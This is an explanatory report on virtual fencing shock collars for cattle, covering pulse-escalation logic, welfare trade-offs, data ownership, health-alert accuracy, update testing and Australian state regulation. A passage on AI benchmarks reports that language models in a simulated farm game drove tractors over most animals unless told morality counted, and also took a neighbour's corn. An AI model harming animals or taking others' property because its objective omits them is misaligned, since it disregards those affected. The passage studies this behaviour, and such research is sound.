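There is no public evidence that Nofence tunes its collars to raise the ratio. Some ways of raising it, such as a longer warning, would be good for the animals. Extending the warning zone further into the paddock would not be, because it would raise the ratio by catching more cows that were going to turn anyway and counting each one as a success.

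Pulses per cow would be a better measure than the ratio, but it can also mislead. A manufacturer could lower it by making every pulse stronger, so that fewer cows needed a second. It would also be zero for a cow too frightened to graze near the edge. Monitoring several measures that fail in different ways is safer. Recording the energy delivered and where each cow grazes would help detect both problems.

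### Why did she keep walking?

The weakest-pulse specification requires the controller to infer why a cow walks on through a pulse. Under the older version of Halter's charter, the system should adjust the pulse to "each animal's tolerance to the aversive cue". This treats walking on as a measure of how much shock the cow can stand, but she may instead be hungry, deaf, frightened or trying to reach her calf.

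If a stronger pulse also fails, that is evidence that the earlier pulse did not fail because it was too weak. The numbers below are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on them.

1. Before the first pulse, the controller puts a 60% chance on her needing a stronger pulse than the one she is about to get, and a 40% chance on some other cause.
2. If the pulse is too weak for her, she walks through it 90% of the time. If something else is driving her, she walks through it 70% of the time. After she does so, the chance that the pulse was just too weak is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.28), or 66%.
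3. The controller tries a stronger pulse. If weakness was the problem, she should now walk through only 30% of the time, but another cause would still drive her through 70% of the time. She walks through, and the chance that weakness is to blame falls to 45%.
4. It tries a still stronger pulse, which a merely unimpressed cow would ignore 10% of the time. She walks through again, and the chance falls to 11%.

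If a cow has not turned back by the third pulse, the strength of the shock is almost certainly not the problem. A rule that raises the energy after each failed pulse therefore gives the strongest shocks when they are least justified. The cow most likely to receive the maximum is one that has a pressing reason to cross or does not understand what is happening to her.

A controller could avoid this by allowing one or two increases in energy and then calling a person. It could also look for patterns in the log that distinguish the causes, since raising the energy on every collar would be the wrong response to a hungry herd.

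Verdon's comparison of four shock strengths adds to the doubts. She suggests that once a shock is strong enough for the animal to feel it clearly, further increases in strength have less and less effect on its behaviour. Two cows in one group of eight produced almost all of the most violent reactions, one receiving 0.3 J shocks and the other 0.1 J. The cow receiving 0.3 J spun in full circles, and Verdon had the cow's collar paused. Verdon thought the spinning was consistent with confusion but might have resulted from the unusual test conditions. Other cows pushed this cow around both before and after the pause.

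A controller that looked only at containment would not have registered a problem with the cow on 0.1 J, provided she turned back. Grumett and Butterworth argue that a system should set the current according to the animal's response to the shock, which can range from an ear movement to crying out or running. In 2022 they knew of no system that could do this. Halter now adjusts the energy for each cow, but its published accounts mention only whether she responds to the cues, not how strongly she reacts to the shock. The main collars on the market all contain accelerometers, so detecting a jump or a spin seems feasible.

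The older charter also builds the inference into its definition of control. A cow has control if she can change direction to avoid the pulse or can ignore the warning "knowing the consequence of doing so". A confused cow does not know the consequence, so a cow that keeps walking can be said to have made a choice only once someone has established that she understands the warning. Whether she does is the point in dispute.

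### When is a shock justified?

No formula can settle how bad a shock is or who should bear it. The manufacturers, the government's advisers and the animal charities start from different comparisons, which explains much of their disagreement.

The manufacturers compare the collar with what farmers do now. Nofence argues that cattle often find a sound clearer than a thin wire, and that ordinary electric fences do not log their shocks. Halter points out in its charter that even experienced staff cannot watch every cow day and night. The alternatives for herding include dogs, motorbikes and quad bikes, which the Animal Welfare Committee accepts can be hard on animals. Workers who round up the last cows for milking often make them walk faster than they would choose, which researchers have linked to lameness, and badly trained dogs or inexperienced people can cause sheep significant stress.

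Independent scientists make a similar argument. In their review, Fisher, Verdon and colleagues point out that a cow cannot predict or control a shock from a wire she hasn't seen. A collar always gives a warning before a shock. More than half the shocks from electric fences land on or around the head, because cows graze underneath the wire.

This is a fair comparison for a farmer choosing between a collar and a live wire, but it sets a low bar. Being gentler than a bad dog handler does not make a shock acceptable if a patient person on foot could do the job. The comparison with dogs is also less one-sided than it sounds. RSPCA Australia's *What are virtual fencing and virtual herding* draws attention to the experiment in which sheep tried harder to avoid an electric pulse than a barking dog. (The barking was a recording, so a real dog might have fared worse.)

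The Animal Welfare Committee compares the shock with the gentlest method that would work, and says anything unpleasant done to an animal must bring it a clear welfare benefit that a method without the unpleasantness could not realistically deliver. Saving the farmer time does not pass this test by itself, though it might if the farmer spent that time looking after the animals. The collar may pass on steep or flooded land that nobody can fence, by opening up better grazing. The case is weaker on a flat dairy farm, where the collar mostly replaces a wire that somebody would otherwise move by hand, and it depends heavily on how far "realistically" allows for cost.

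Grumett and Butterworth, who were members of the committee, explain the reasons in more detail. They hold that pain is bad in itself, that people owe more to animals under their control than to others, and that pain can be justified if it prevents a greater harm. If the harm is grave, such as being hit by a car or train, an electric or virtual fence is not reliable enough and the animals need a solid barrier. If the harm is minor, such as standing on muddy ground, the farmer should ask whether the pain is proportionate and whether draining the field or moving the herd would work instead. That leaves a fairly narrow range of cases in which shocks are the right choice. One objection is that this test leaves out much of what people want from grazing, including affordable food and the protection of wild plants. Grumett and Butterworth acknowledge that in conservation grazing the ecological reasons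 may outweigh the welfare ones.

They also object that collars burden some animals more than others, and they suggest leaving some, including slow learners, without collars to follow the herd. All 12 dairy cows in the trial by Lomax and colleagues could benefit from better-managed grass, but three got far more shocks than the rest. Most farmers who spoke to the Animal Welfare Committee thought leaving animals uncollared would fail if too few wore collars, because those without would wander off and distress the animals left behind. The committee recommended collaring every weaned animal until there is better research.

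Even so, Grumett and Butterworth would let companies go on developing and selling the collars while researchers study the harms. RSPCA Australia wants extensive research to show that the risk is minimal before virtual fencing is used on species other than cattle, on deaf animals, on cows with calves at foot or to actively herd animals. It supports fencing and herding methods that avoid unpleasant stimuli, such as plain wire fences. Its concern about herding rests partly on a study in which 70% of the shocks during training came while cows were being moved. In the notation of the hard limit, RSPCA Australia sets K at zero in all these cases.

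The committee recommends combining two of the specifications by using the weakest pulse that controls each animal, within fixed limits on strength, number and duration. This is probably the best available combination, because the limits reduce the harm when the search for the weakest pulse goes wrong. Neither specification addresses the committee's prior question of whether a gentler method would work.

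### Shock-free alternatives

Cows can learn to come to a sound. FutureDairy's *Calling the Cows Home* (2015) reported that researchers at the Australian dairy programme had trained cows to respond to a sound, and that each cow might learn her own call. Some dairy farmers spend more than seven hours a week fetching the herd, so they have a reason to want this. In Swedish work with milking robots, most cows learned to walk to the machine on a signal when they were in a closed part of the barn nearby, but their response at pasture was variable and fairly low.

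Fisher and colleagues conclude that neither unpleasant sounds without a shock nor rewards appear to work for managing cows at pasture. Two of the three studies they cite, including one from 2025, trained cows to visit a milking robot, and the third tested whether broadcast sounds could influence where cattle went. None of them rewarded a cow for turning back at a boundary, so the conclusion is better supported for calling cows in than for keeping them inside a boundary.

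Rewarding a cow at a boundary would be difficult. The reward has to reach her where she turned, within seconds, and be more attractive than the grass on the other side. A milking robot can offer feed at a fixed point, but a collar carries no feed. Using only a warning sound is also a problem, because animals stop responding to it if nothing unpleasant ever follows.

Moving a herd is more promising, since the destination can be the reward. Halter's herding system for beef cattle already gives no pulse for standing still, while its dairy system does. Fresh grass attracts cattle more than a milking shed, which may explain the difference. But the beef system shows that a gentler method of herding exists for some cattle, so by the committee's test the dairy system's pulse is harder to justify than a pulse at a boundary.

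Other substitutes for the shock remain mostly untested. *Can Sound Alone Act as a Virtual Barrier for Horses?* reports that researchers have tried sound, vibration and light as deterrents, although most systems still rely on electricity. Grumett and Butterworth mention replacing the electric pulse with a vibrating motor but do not know whether it would contain a whole herd or be much kinder. The Animal Welfare Committee lists a pushing probe, heat and a spray as possibilities, all of them meant to be unpleasant. It wants researchers to look for ways to train animals without shocks and, if those prove reliable, farmers to phase out shock training quickly. A company that already sells a working shock collar has little commercial reason to pay for that research.

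The surest way to reduce shocks without new technology is to give animals less reason to approach the boundary, by providing larger paddocks, more feed, and water and shade well inside the line. A system optimising any of the three specifications would not find this solution, because the boundary is fixed in all of them.

### Counting an animal's interests in an automated system

Designers have begun to treat animals as users of technology. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) describes animal-computer interaction as a field covering technology designed with, for and by animals, and cites calls to extend AI ethics to animals affected by automated decisions. *Human-computer interactions with farm animals* (2024), based on a workshop with more than 150 participants, argues that farm technology should serve the individual animal before productivity. In discussing poultry,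 it warns that averages across large groups can hide problems in individuals.

For a collar, this means treating the sound as a control that the cow operates. Some cows operate it skilfully. Fisher and colleagues describe cows walking backwards, or along the line, to get a few extra bites of grass, but a deaf cow cannot operate it at all. A designer who thought of cows as users would ask how many cannot work the control, which a 96% success ratio does not measure.

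Researchers have also started to test whether AI systems take animals into account without being told to. Several of these tests only ask a language model questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes one, SpeciesismBench, in which leading models recognised statements that devalue animals but rarely condemned them. The paper argues that such tests do not show what a model will do once it can act.

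*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested the actions of nine language models on a simulated farm, where each ran two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal stood in the way, the game paused and the model chose between driving over it, with no fuel penalty, and steering round it, which usually used two units of fuel. The tractors always had enough fuel to spare every animal and finish the harvest. Hitting a rock used up ten units, and every model avoided rocks almost perfectly, so the models understood the controls.

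How the models treated the animals depended mostly on their instructions. When told that their conduct as moral agents would count towards the score, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Without that instruction, the six reasoning models with usable results in both conditions drove over at least 84%. In a separate test, Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the treatment of animals was part of the score, and the rate fell from 19% to 0.6% in one and from 7.5% to 0.4% in the other.

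GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 712 encounters and also brought in the most corn, so sparing animals did not have to reduce the harvest much. The same may be true of collars. A system can give almost no weight to an interest that its objective leaves out, even when respecting that interest would barely affect its performance.

The experiment also tests the weighted-sum approach, because avoiding each animal uses fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when steering round one used a single unit of fuel and 39% when it used eight. A model following a hard limit would not have changed its behaviour with the amount of fuel. A general instruction to be moral also worked less well alongside other instructions. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%, and the share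 Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over from about 4% to 39%.

These were language models in a game, and a collar's controller is a different kind of software, but the two may be combined. AgTechNavigator reported in February 2026 that Nofence was developing its platform towards "AI-assisted grazing", in which software might one day suggest where to put the boundary. A general instruction to respect welfare would protect animals poorly in such a system, and a limit on expected shocks would be better.

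The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, and the line about morality did not reduce the theft. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the line worked for animals because the game stopped and spelled out the choice each time, which it never did for the corn. Drawing a paddock is similar to taking the corn. It may cause more shocks than any setting in the collar, yet nothing stops the farmer to point this out. The Animal Welfare Committee wants the apps to catch layouts with no water or shelter. They could also estimate the shocks from past records, and tell a farmer about to put 100 cows on a quarter of the land to expect about 80 pulses a day, including 13 each for three of the cows.

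## Who checks the system, and what should they be able to see?

An app could estimate how many shocks a new paddock will cause only by using the collars' records. Those records are also the best evidence of how often collars shock animals, but hardly anyone except the farmer and the manufacturer currently sees them.

### What the collars record

In *Supplementary Questions* (2024), its written answers to the New South Wales parliament, Halter says it monitors every sound, vibration and pulse that each cow gets. From these it calculates a "reinforcement rate", the percentage of warning cues that escalate to a pulse, which is the reverse of the success ratio. Halter also tracks each cow's position and how much she grazes, ruminates, moves and rests.

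Nofence logs every pulse. According to AgTechNavigator, farmers can look up each animal's pulses in the app and switch off its collar immediately. Halter's *Animal health benefits* describes an app that shows farmers each dairy cow's grazing, rumination, rest, movement and position, but does not mention pulses.

Halter and Nofence may not count shocks in the same way. Halter defines a "shock event" as one pulse or several delivered almost instantaneously. Three shocks a week from a Halter collar could therefore mean more than three pulses, and nobody can compare that figure with Nofence's without knowing how many pulses an event contains.

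| Who | What they can see, going by public accounts |
|---|---|
| Farmer | Position, behaviour and alerts for each animal, and each pulse in Nofence's app |
| Manufacturer | Records from every collar on every farm |
| Vet | Whatever the farmer chooses to show |
| Government inspector | No routine access |
| Researcher | Whatever the company or the farmer agrees to supply |
| Public | Summary figures that the company chooses to publish |

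The Animal Welfare Committee said in 2022 that collar data could serve as objective evidence of good or poor care, but only if the data were held in Britain or someone other than the farmer had a legal duty to disclose them there. Every system it examined relied on remote servers, which could be abroad. An inspector who suspects that a herd gets too many shocks may therefore have to ask the farmer for the data.

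### Who owns the data

Contracts for farm technology have often given the company ownership of the raw data and the right to sell it or pool it with other farms' data. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Nebraska's Agricultural Data Privacy Act and Similar State Efforts* warns that farmers may sign these contracts without understanding what they are giving away.

In April 2026 Nebraska became the first American state to establish in law that farmers own the data from their operations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Nebraska Signs First-in-the-Nation Agricultural Data Privacy Act Into Law* that a technology company keeps only a non-exclusive right to use the data to provide services, maintain equipment and carry out authorised processing. The company cannot sell the data without the farmer's written consent. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to update their contracts.

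Nofence announced in November 2026 that it would apply the same data terms to new and existing customers in all 50 states (Gethin, 2026, *Nofence extends US agricultural data policy to all its customers*). Despite the article's title, the policy sets no terms for farmers outside the United States. In September, when it launched its N3 collar, Nofence had said more generally that farmers always own their data and can access them without asking. A Nebraska statute now provides that right. Elsewhere it depends on a company's promise or contract, and contracts can change. Halter's *Terms of service*, for example, let the company alter them from time to time.

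Owning the data protects farmers from the company but does little for their animals. The Nebraska act's stated aims are to protect the "economic value" of the data and the autonomy of producers. Farmers can choose whether to share the log with a vet or an animal welfare inspector, and those whose animals get the most shocks have the most reason to refuse. The act could also make research harder. If a company can use records only to serve the farm they came from, it may need every farmer's permission to pool them for outside scientists.

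### The maker of the controller also holds the evidence

A manufacturer writes the software that controls when animals are shocked and holds the only complete record of the shocks. It also chooses which figures to publish and what counts as a problem. Halter's charter commits it to recording incidents in which a system failure causes significant pain or distress. The company can share these incidents with a regulator "if appropriate", but it decides when that is.

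Halter has set alarms for unusual pulse counts and reinforcement rates, and the most serious ones automatically phone on-call staff, even at night. The staff find the cause and, if necessary, tell the farmer how to fix it. Few farms have anything comparable for their electric fences. But Halter has not published the alarm thresholds or how often they trigger calls, so outsiders can't judge whether a cow getting 15 pulses a week would set off an alarm.

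Contracts can also keep problems hidden. Helen Beattie, a vet, runs Veterinarians for Animal Welfare Aotearoa (VAWA), a New Zealand charity that wrote a code of conduct for the industry. In *Code of Ethical Conduct for Virtual Fencing Technology*, Beattie (2026) objects to non-disclosure agreements because they stop people from identifying, sharing and fixing problems. She quotes a clause from an unnamed company's contract that forbids customers from disparaging the service in public, including on social media.

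Company funding also complicates the independent evidence. The Tasmanian Institute of Agriculture's *Virtual fencing research* (2026) lists Halter and the Tasmanian government as funders of the programme that Verdon leads. Her findings do not all favour Halter, since her comparison of shock strengths casts doubt on the value of its adaptive pulse. But as a funder, the company has a say in which questions get money.

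The manufacturers reply, correctly, that ordinary fences record nothing. Nofence says its level of oversight is "simply not possible with traditional electric fencing". Halter told the New South Wales parliament that it can use each cow's records to investigate an incident, then develop a fix and send it to hundreds of farms within days, whereas conventional farms have "no monitoring, no data".

An electric fence wire is much easier for an outsider to check than a virtual fencing collar. The wire gives a pulse to whatever touches it, and anyone with a fence tester can measure the voltage. Nobody can tell by looking at a collar what its software will do to a hungry cow. The collar's log makes up for that only if someone other than the manufacturer can read it.

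Halter asked the parliament to regulate welfare outcomes instead of "inputs" such as how the cues operate, because rules about inputs could hold back better designs. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it works only if the regulator can see the outcomes. The most direct record of them is the number of pulses each animal gets, so Halter's position strengthens the case for giving the regulator access to that record.

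### How good are the health alerts?

Virtual fencing collars now also monitor the cows that wear them. Monil added a calving alert in October 2026, according to *The virtual fence is the starting point* (Daily, 2026). Nofence's N3 collar sends calving alerts, gives scores that indicate when a cow is in heat, and tracks rumination. Halter compares each cow's behaviour with her own past behaviour and with that of the rest of her herd, and alerts the farmer if it differs from both.

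Two measures of an alert's quality are its sensitivity, the share of sick animals it catches, and its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common illness is.

*Automated detection of health disorders in lactating dairy cattle on pasture* (Brassel, Rohrssen and colleagues, 2019) reports an independent test of collars worn by 109 cows on an Irish farm for 66 days. The collars monitored the cows but did not fence them. They sent an alert when a cow moved less, grazed less and lay down more, and a vet then examined her. Three of the 31 alerts were correct. One cow had an infected udder, one had pneumonia and one had a partly prolapsed rectum. The other 28 alerts were false alarms, so the positive predictive value was about 10%, with a plausible range of 2% to 26%.

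The collars raised 28 false alarms over 7,194 cow-days (109 cows for 66 days), or one for every 257 cow-days. This rate is low, but so few of the cows were ill that false alarms still outnumbered real cases. Many of the false alarms followed heavy rain and wind, or a delay that kept the herd indoors after milking.

The collars still did better than the farmer, who watched the herd four times a day for about half an hour. The farmer raised two alerts, both wrong, and had not yet noticed any of the three illnesses when the collars flagged them.

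Brassel and colleagues studied only one farm, and all the cows had calved at least 40 days earlier, so they were past the period when illness is most common. The vet did not assess lameness, so a lame cow may have counted as a false alarm. Because the vet examined only cows with alerts, the study could not measure what share of sick cows triggered an alert. Brassel and colleagues cite an indoor test of a different collar on recently calved cows, in which 58% of alerts were correct.

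Makers of virtual fencing collars have published much less. Halter reports that it sends alerts for about 80% of cases in a test set of cows with visible changes in behaviour. This figure excludes sick cows whose behaviour did not change, which Halter acknowledges can happen, and Halter gives no false alarm rate. Halter also finds rapid declines harder to detect, because a collapsing cow can look like a resting one. There seems to be no published independent test of any virtual fencing collar's health alerts.

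Halter told the New South Wales parliament that it had alerted farmers to more than 260,000 cows showing signs of illness in the previous 12 months. It managed about 200,000 animals at the time, so that is an average of at least 1.3 alerts per animal. Nobody can tell how many of those cows were ill without a record of what the farmers found.

The same arithmetic applies to calving alerts. *Accuracy to Predict the Onset of Calving in Dairy Farms* lists earlier sensor tests in which one neck collar detected 59% to 79% of cows about to calve (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alert for 80% to 93% of the others (its specificity). In a herd of 100 with two cows about to calve, a collar at the top of both ranges would detect 1.6 of them on average and raise about seven false alarms.

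Farmers can use Halter's high-sensitivity setting to detect more sick cows, but a smaller share of the alerts will be correct. *Early Implementation and the Future of Individual Cow Monitoring Technology* (Burton, 2022) found that New Zealand users of cow-monitoring technology were generally satisfied, but recommended making health alerts less sensitive and taking the weather into account.

*Near Real-Time Calving Detection in Grazing Cows Using GNSS-Derived Behavioral Anomalies* suggests that farmers in remote places or short of staff may prefer fewer alerts, even if that means missing some calvings. On those farms, where people see the animals least, a less sensitive setting would also remove some of the protection the alerts provide.

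The behaviour data from collars also has gaps. In *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System*, software recognised grazing, ruminating and lying well from a collar's motion sensor, but was worse at recognising standing and walking, the behaviours most likely to reveal a lame cow or one that has frozen in fear. The software was trained on labelled observations of only three animals.

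Even accurate alerts would not justify the shock, because a farmer can buy a collar that only monitors, like the one the Irish cows wore. For this reason, Beattie wants makers to separate the welfare benefits of virtual fencing from those of collecting health data.

### Updates after the trial

Halter can change the software on a collar while an animal is wearing it. When the company releases an update, most collars receive it within 24 hours. Its founder, Craig Piggott, told the Otago Daily Times, in *Feed intake software in progress*, that the company usually updates the collars every fortnight and the app many times a day. At that rate, a collar runs about 26 versions of the software in a year, and a four-week trial could span two or three.

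Most updates probably have no effect on when a cow gets a pulse, but some matter a great deal. Halter raised its maximum pulse from 0.18 J to 0.45 J after the Tasmanian trial of 80 cows, so the trial is poor evidence about cows that now get the strongest pulses.

Fast updates help animals when they fix a fault, but they can also spread a mistake to every herd at once. Halter's charter requires the company to be able to reverse a harmful update, but does not require it to test updates on a small number of animals first, though Halter may well do so.

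Running a full welfare trial on every version would be impossible because the next version would arrive before the trial ended. A workable procedure would choose the tests for each version based on what had changed.

1. The company gives each version a number, keeps a copy and stamps the number on every logged pulse. Researchers report the version they tested.
2. Before release, engineers run the new controller on stored records to find the moments when it would act differently from the old one. This can't show what the cow would have done next.
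3. If the update could change when or how strongly animals get pulses, the company sends it to a random selection of farms and leaves a similar group on the old version.
4. It compares the two groups' pulses, including those of the most-shocked animals, and reverses the update if they rise by more than a limit set in advance.
5. A stronger or longer pulse, or use on a new species, goes back to independent researchers for a trial that also measures behaviour and stress.

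The comparison between farms could detect much smaller differences than the published trials. With 100 of Halter's farms on the new version and 100 on the old, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between farms. A trial with four groups behind each fence needs a difference of 2.4 standard deviations for the same chance. But the logs can show only changes in cues, pulses and movement, so the comparison would not detect a new pulse that hurt more but turned cows just as often.

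### Does remote monitoring add to inspection or replace it?

Collars can monitor animals at night, when farmers are not watching. The Animal Welfare Committee thought that alerts when an animal stops moving could bring someone quickly to a cow that is lame, calving or stuck in a bog. Showing each animal's location on a map also makes the herd quicker to find on a large hillside, which leaves more time for looking at the animals.

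The committee nevertheless recommended that remote monitoring not replace regular inspection by a person. It worried that virtual fencing, combined with milking robots, automatic feeders and drones, could greatly reduce animals' contact with people, with unintended effects on the animals' welfare. Beattie adds that farmers may lose their skill with animals.

Manufacturers send mixed messages about in-person checks. Halter writes that its system is not a substitute for a farmer's care and observation. AgriNews reports that Nofence's N3 helps farmers find animals that need attention "with less in-person observation". Nofence's product chief, Jeff Glasson, argues that farmers lack time rather than knowledge, and that continuous monitoring means they don't have to guess when to check.

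Checking animals only when the system sends an alert is risky, because people and collars can detect different problems. A collar can detect a fall in rumination before a cow looks ill, while a person can see a sore under the collar, a thin cow or an empty trough. The VAWA slides list ulcers, calluses and swellings among collar injuries, and a cow can have any of these without moving differently.

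Suppose the collar detects 80% of sick cows and a daily walk through the herd detects 60%, each independently of the other. Together they detect 92%. If the farmer stops the walks, the figure drops to 80%. That is still better than the walk alone, but the walk was the only chance of detecting an illness or injury that does not alter a cow's movement.

The cattle-worn cameras that Gallagher is considering could narrow that gap, because Nason reports that they would also monitor the weight and health of other cattle in the herd. The Tasmanian institute also plans to compare herds with Halter collars to other commercial herds on lameness and the bond between cows and people. That should give some evidence on what happens when people have less to do with the cows.

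### A monitoring scheme

Most of what a good scheme needs already exists in some form. The numbers below are proposals for trained cattle and should be adjusted based on a pilot.

| Part | What happens | In use now? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse distribution | Each farm and software version gets a weekly report of pulses for the median animal, the top 5% and the most-shocked animal | Makers have the data, and Nofence farmers can see each animal's pulses. No maker seems to publish the distribution |
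| Trigger for inspection | Someone goes to watch any animal that gets more than ten pulses in a week or a pulse after every warning | Partly. Halter has alarms, with unpublished thresholds |
| Move to other fencing | An animal still over the limit two weeks later goes behind a physical fence | The Animal Welfare Committee recommends moving such animals. Halter alerts the farmer, who decides |
| Checks by eye | Someone looks at every animal's neck, gait and condition, and at the water | Ordinary good practice, though it varies between farms |
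| Outside audit | Independent assessors check a random sample of animals and their logs | No maker describes one |
| Incident reports | Farmers and makers report injuries, mass escapes and faulty updates to an outside body | Halter keeps a log and can share it |

The distribution of shocks across animals would show the few heavily shocked animals that an average hides. The report should count individual pulses, not shock events. It should also include the number of warnings and the size of the paddock, so that a farm can't look good just because its cows stay away from the boundary.

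A trigger based on the number of pulses avoids the main weakness of health alerts, because the collar counts pulses directly but has to infer illness from movement. Most of these alerts would therefore have the right count, even if some pulses never reached the skin. The workload looks manageable. If a limit of ten pulses flagged about 5% of cows, as it would have in one week of the Tasmanian trial, a farmer with 500 cows would have roughly 25 to check each week, or three or four a day. Before moving a cow, the farmer should swap her collar and check the boundary, since either may be the cause of the high count.

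An audit can be small. If 1% of animals have a serious problem, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The animals should come from many farms, as cows in one herd share paddocks and a farmer. The assessors would need to choose the sample themselves and get the raw logs directly from the company. They should also measure the output of some collars and look for gaps in the records, because a collar without a signal keeps enforcing the boundary but cannot send data.

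VAWA's code asks manufacturers to form an association and set minimum standards, according to Country-Wide's *World-first ethics code released for virtual fencing*. An association could quickly agree on how to count a shock, which would make the products comparable, but it would be a poor auditor because its members would be judging their own collars. Vets are better placed to audit, since many already visit the farms, although the farmer usually pays them. Notes from a 2025 meeting, published by the New Zealand Veterinary Association (NZVA), suggest that sensor data could verify animals' experiences for consumers and others, and add that good stockmanship is still essential.

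Incident reports would depend on farmers being free to make them. A farmer who has promised not to disparage the service takes a legal risk by publicly describing how a herd ran through a fence, so collar contracts would need a written exemption for reports about animal welfare.

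## What do regulators require before animals may wear these collars?

Farmers in Victoria may use only collar systems that the state has approved. In New South Wales, farmers may use any system that meets a set of conditions, and will probably have to ask the seller whether it does. British farmers don't need approval to use a collar system.

Governments have taken four approaches. Some ban the collars outside research. Others must approve each product before farmers can buy it. New South Wales sets rules for the people who use the collars but does not approve products. Elsewhere, farmers are mostly subject to general animal welfare law, which usually matters only after an animal has suffered.

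| Approach | Where | Animals that farmers may collar | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Switzerland, Germany, Denmark | None outside trials, at least when the published trials took place | Not applicable |
| Approval of named products | Norway | Goats, then cattle and sheep | 2017 and 2020 |
| | Western Australia | Cattle, with eShepherd only | 2022 |
| | Victoria | Cattle | 10 December 2025 |
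| | South Australia | Cattle | December 2025 |
| Rules on use | New South Wales | Beef and dairy cattle | 12 December 2025 |
| General welfare law or principles | Queensland, Tasmania, Northern Territory, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | No separate list for collars | New Northern Territory rules in late 2025 |

Sweden allowed commercial use from January 2026.

The rules can also differ by species within one state. According to Agriculture Victoria's *Virtual fencing for livestock*, licensed researchers may put shock collars on sheep, goats, pigs, camels, alpacas and llamas, but farmers may not.

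### Australia's national guide

Australia's states and territories each make their own rules on virtual fencing, and in 2021 they began a joint project to make them more consistent. The Department of Agriculture's *Virtual fencing technology* describes the project's history. Officials from five states and the federal government commissioned a literature review by Fisher and Cornish, then met three suppliers during 2024. One supplier invited several of the officials to see its collars on a dairy farm and a beef farm, and those visits influenced some states' decisions. A separate group of scientists, vets, farm lobbies and welfare organisations met six times.

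Australian officials had a draft welfare guide by late 2024, and the states consulted on it in mid-2025. Australian Dairy Farmers' *Post-Consultation Feedback on draft Australian Animal Welfare Guide* (2025) followed a consultation session that New South Wales held on 1 August.

The officials last revised the guide in March 2026 and closed the project in June. States may use the guide "as they see fit", and nobody will update it, although the department acknowledges that the technology and research are still developing. By March, New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia had each written their own rules within the same month, and the rules differed from state to state.

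### New South Wales regulates the user

New South Wales changed its law after a lower house committee inquired into a 2024 bill on virtual stock fencing. When it announced the change, the NSW Government said it had considered the committee's recommendations and the views of farmers, suppliers, enforcement agencies and Phil Donato, the state MP for Orange.

Halter told the inquiry that the state should regulate welfare outcomes and leave the design of the cues to manufacturers. The state largely took this approach. It adopted a guide of principles and "outcomes-based criteria", and neither its factsheet nor its published answers to questions set a maximum strength or number of pulses. It did set some rules for design and use. The NSW Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Amendment (Virtual Fencing) Regulation* and the NSW Government's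 *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Regulation (Virtual Fencing) Amendment 2025* summarise these rules.

- The collar must give a sound or vibration before any electric pulse.
- Users can move the boundary but cannot trigger a cue or pulse themselves.
- The manufacturer or supplier must train the user.
- The user must be on the same property as the cattle when activating the device, and must be satisfied that someone will monitor it and can switch it off or remove it.
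- A physical barrier must still surround the property. A virtual boundary can extend onto a neighbour's land only if both landholders agree in writing.
- Farmers may use cues to herd a whole herd, but not to separate animals from it.
- Nobody may use the collars for biosecurity, such as keeping diseased cattle apart.

The physical barrier protects drivers and neighbours, and it could also help the cattle. A lockout lets some animals through the virtual boundary, which is dangerous if a road lies beyond it. If a solid fence stands there instead, an escape is much less serious, so the maker can have the collar stop the pulses sooner.

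The rule about being on the property would prevent a farmer from activating collars from a hotel room during a flood, the kind of use Gallagher's Rob Clayton recommended. If "activated" means only switching on a newly fitted collar, the farmer could still move the boundary from anywhere. If it also covers setting each new boundary, scheduled moves would be legal only while the farmer is on the property.

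New South Wales law also requires the controller to use "behavioural algorithms that enable rapid associative learning", but the state has not asked makers to submit the software or any test results before sale. Farmers who want to know which collars are legal can read the government's educational material or contact the suppliers. An inspector could check fairly easily whether a sound comes before the pulse, but would struggle to check whether an algorithm helps cattle learn.

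To limit repeated shocks, the state's guide says collars should stop giving cues once an animal reaches a set limit, and should not start again until a person or system has assessed why it did not respond. Farmers should stop using the collar on cattle that fail to learn. Collars can also pause automatically because of an animal's behaviour, its location or a lost connection. After a more serious stoppage, only the user can turn the collar back on.

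The government's published answers do not specify the limit on pulses, or how many failures show that an animal has not learned. A maker could therefore set a limit of 20 pulses in ten minutes, as one system did during training in Britain, and argue that it had complied. A court might disagree, because causing unnecessary pain is still an offence and the government expects courts to use the guide in such cases.

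The government tells farmers that research shows virtual fencing "does not compromise animal welfare", but the trials have been too small to establish that. It also says the pulse is less than a tenth as strong as an electric fence's, which is not true of many small portable fences.

New South Wales will review the rules after two years, around December 2027. The state does not routinely collect pulse records, but under the guide, providers should keep welfare data for at least three years. Reviewers should therefore still be able to request records from the first farms.

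### Who is allowed to give the shock

In all three states, no person may shock an animal directly through its collar. New South Wales compares cattle collars with dog shock collars, which are illegal there, and considers the cattle systems acceptable because their designers took animal behaviour into account and built in safeguards. Victoria allows shock collars on dogs for training, to stop barking or to confine them, and on cats to confine them.

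In South Australia, a farmer may not press a button to make a cow's collar shock her, but may use a hand-held electric goad on her. The South Australian Government's *Animal Welfare Regulations 2012* (2012), in the December 2025 version, require the person to use the goad sparingly, keep it away from her face and udder, and leave her room to move away.

These laws move the decision to shock from a person, who might be angry or careless, to the controller. That probably prevents some cruelty, but it also makes the animal's protection depend on how well the controller works, so regulators have more reason to examine a controller than a goad.

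### Victoria and South Australia approve products

Victoria announced its rules on 10 December 2025. Collar makers apply to the agriculture minister, whose department should decide within 60 days. Approvals last up to three years. Agriculture Victoria's *Guidance notes for electronic collar system approval applications* lists the evidence makers must supply.

The most demanding requirement is that the level, duration and frequency of the shock be "the minimum necessary" to contain or herd the animal. Makers will find this hard to prove. In Verdon's study, cows reacted much the same to 0.1 J and 0.45 J, so a maker would need other evidence that any cow needs the stronger pulse. The guidance also does not explain whether minimising strength or frequency should take priority when the two conflict.

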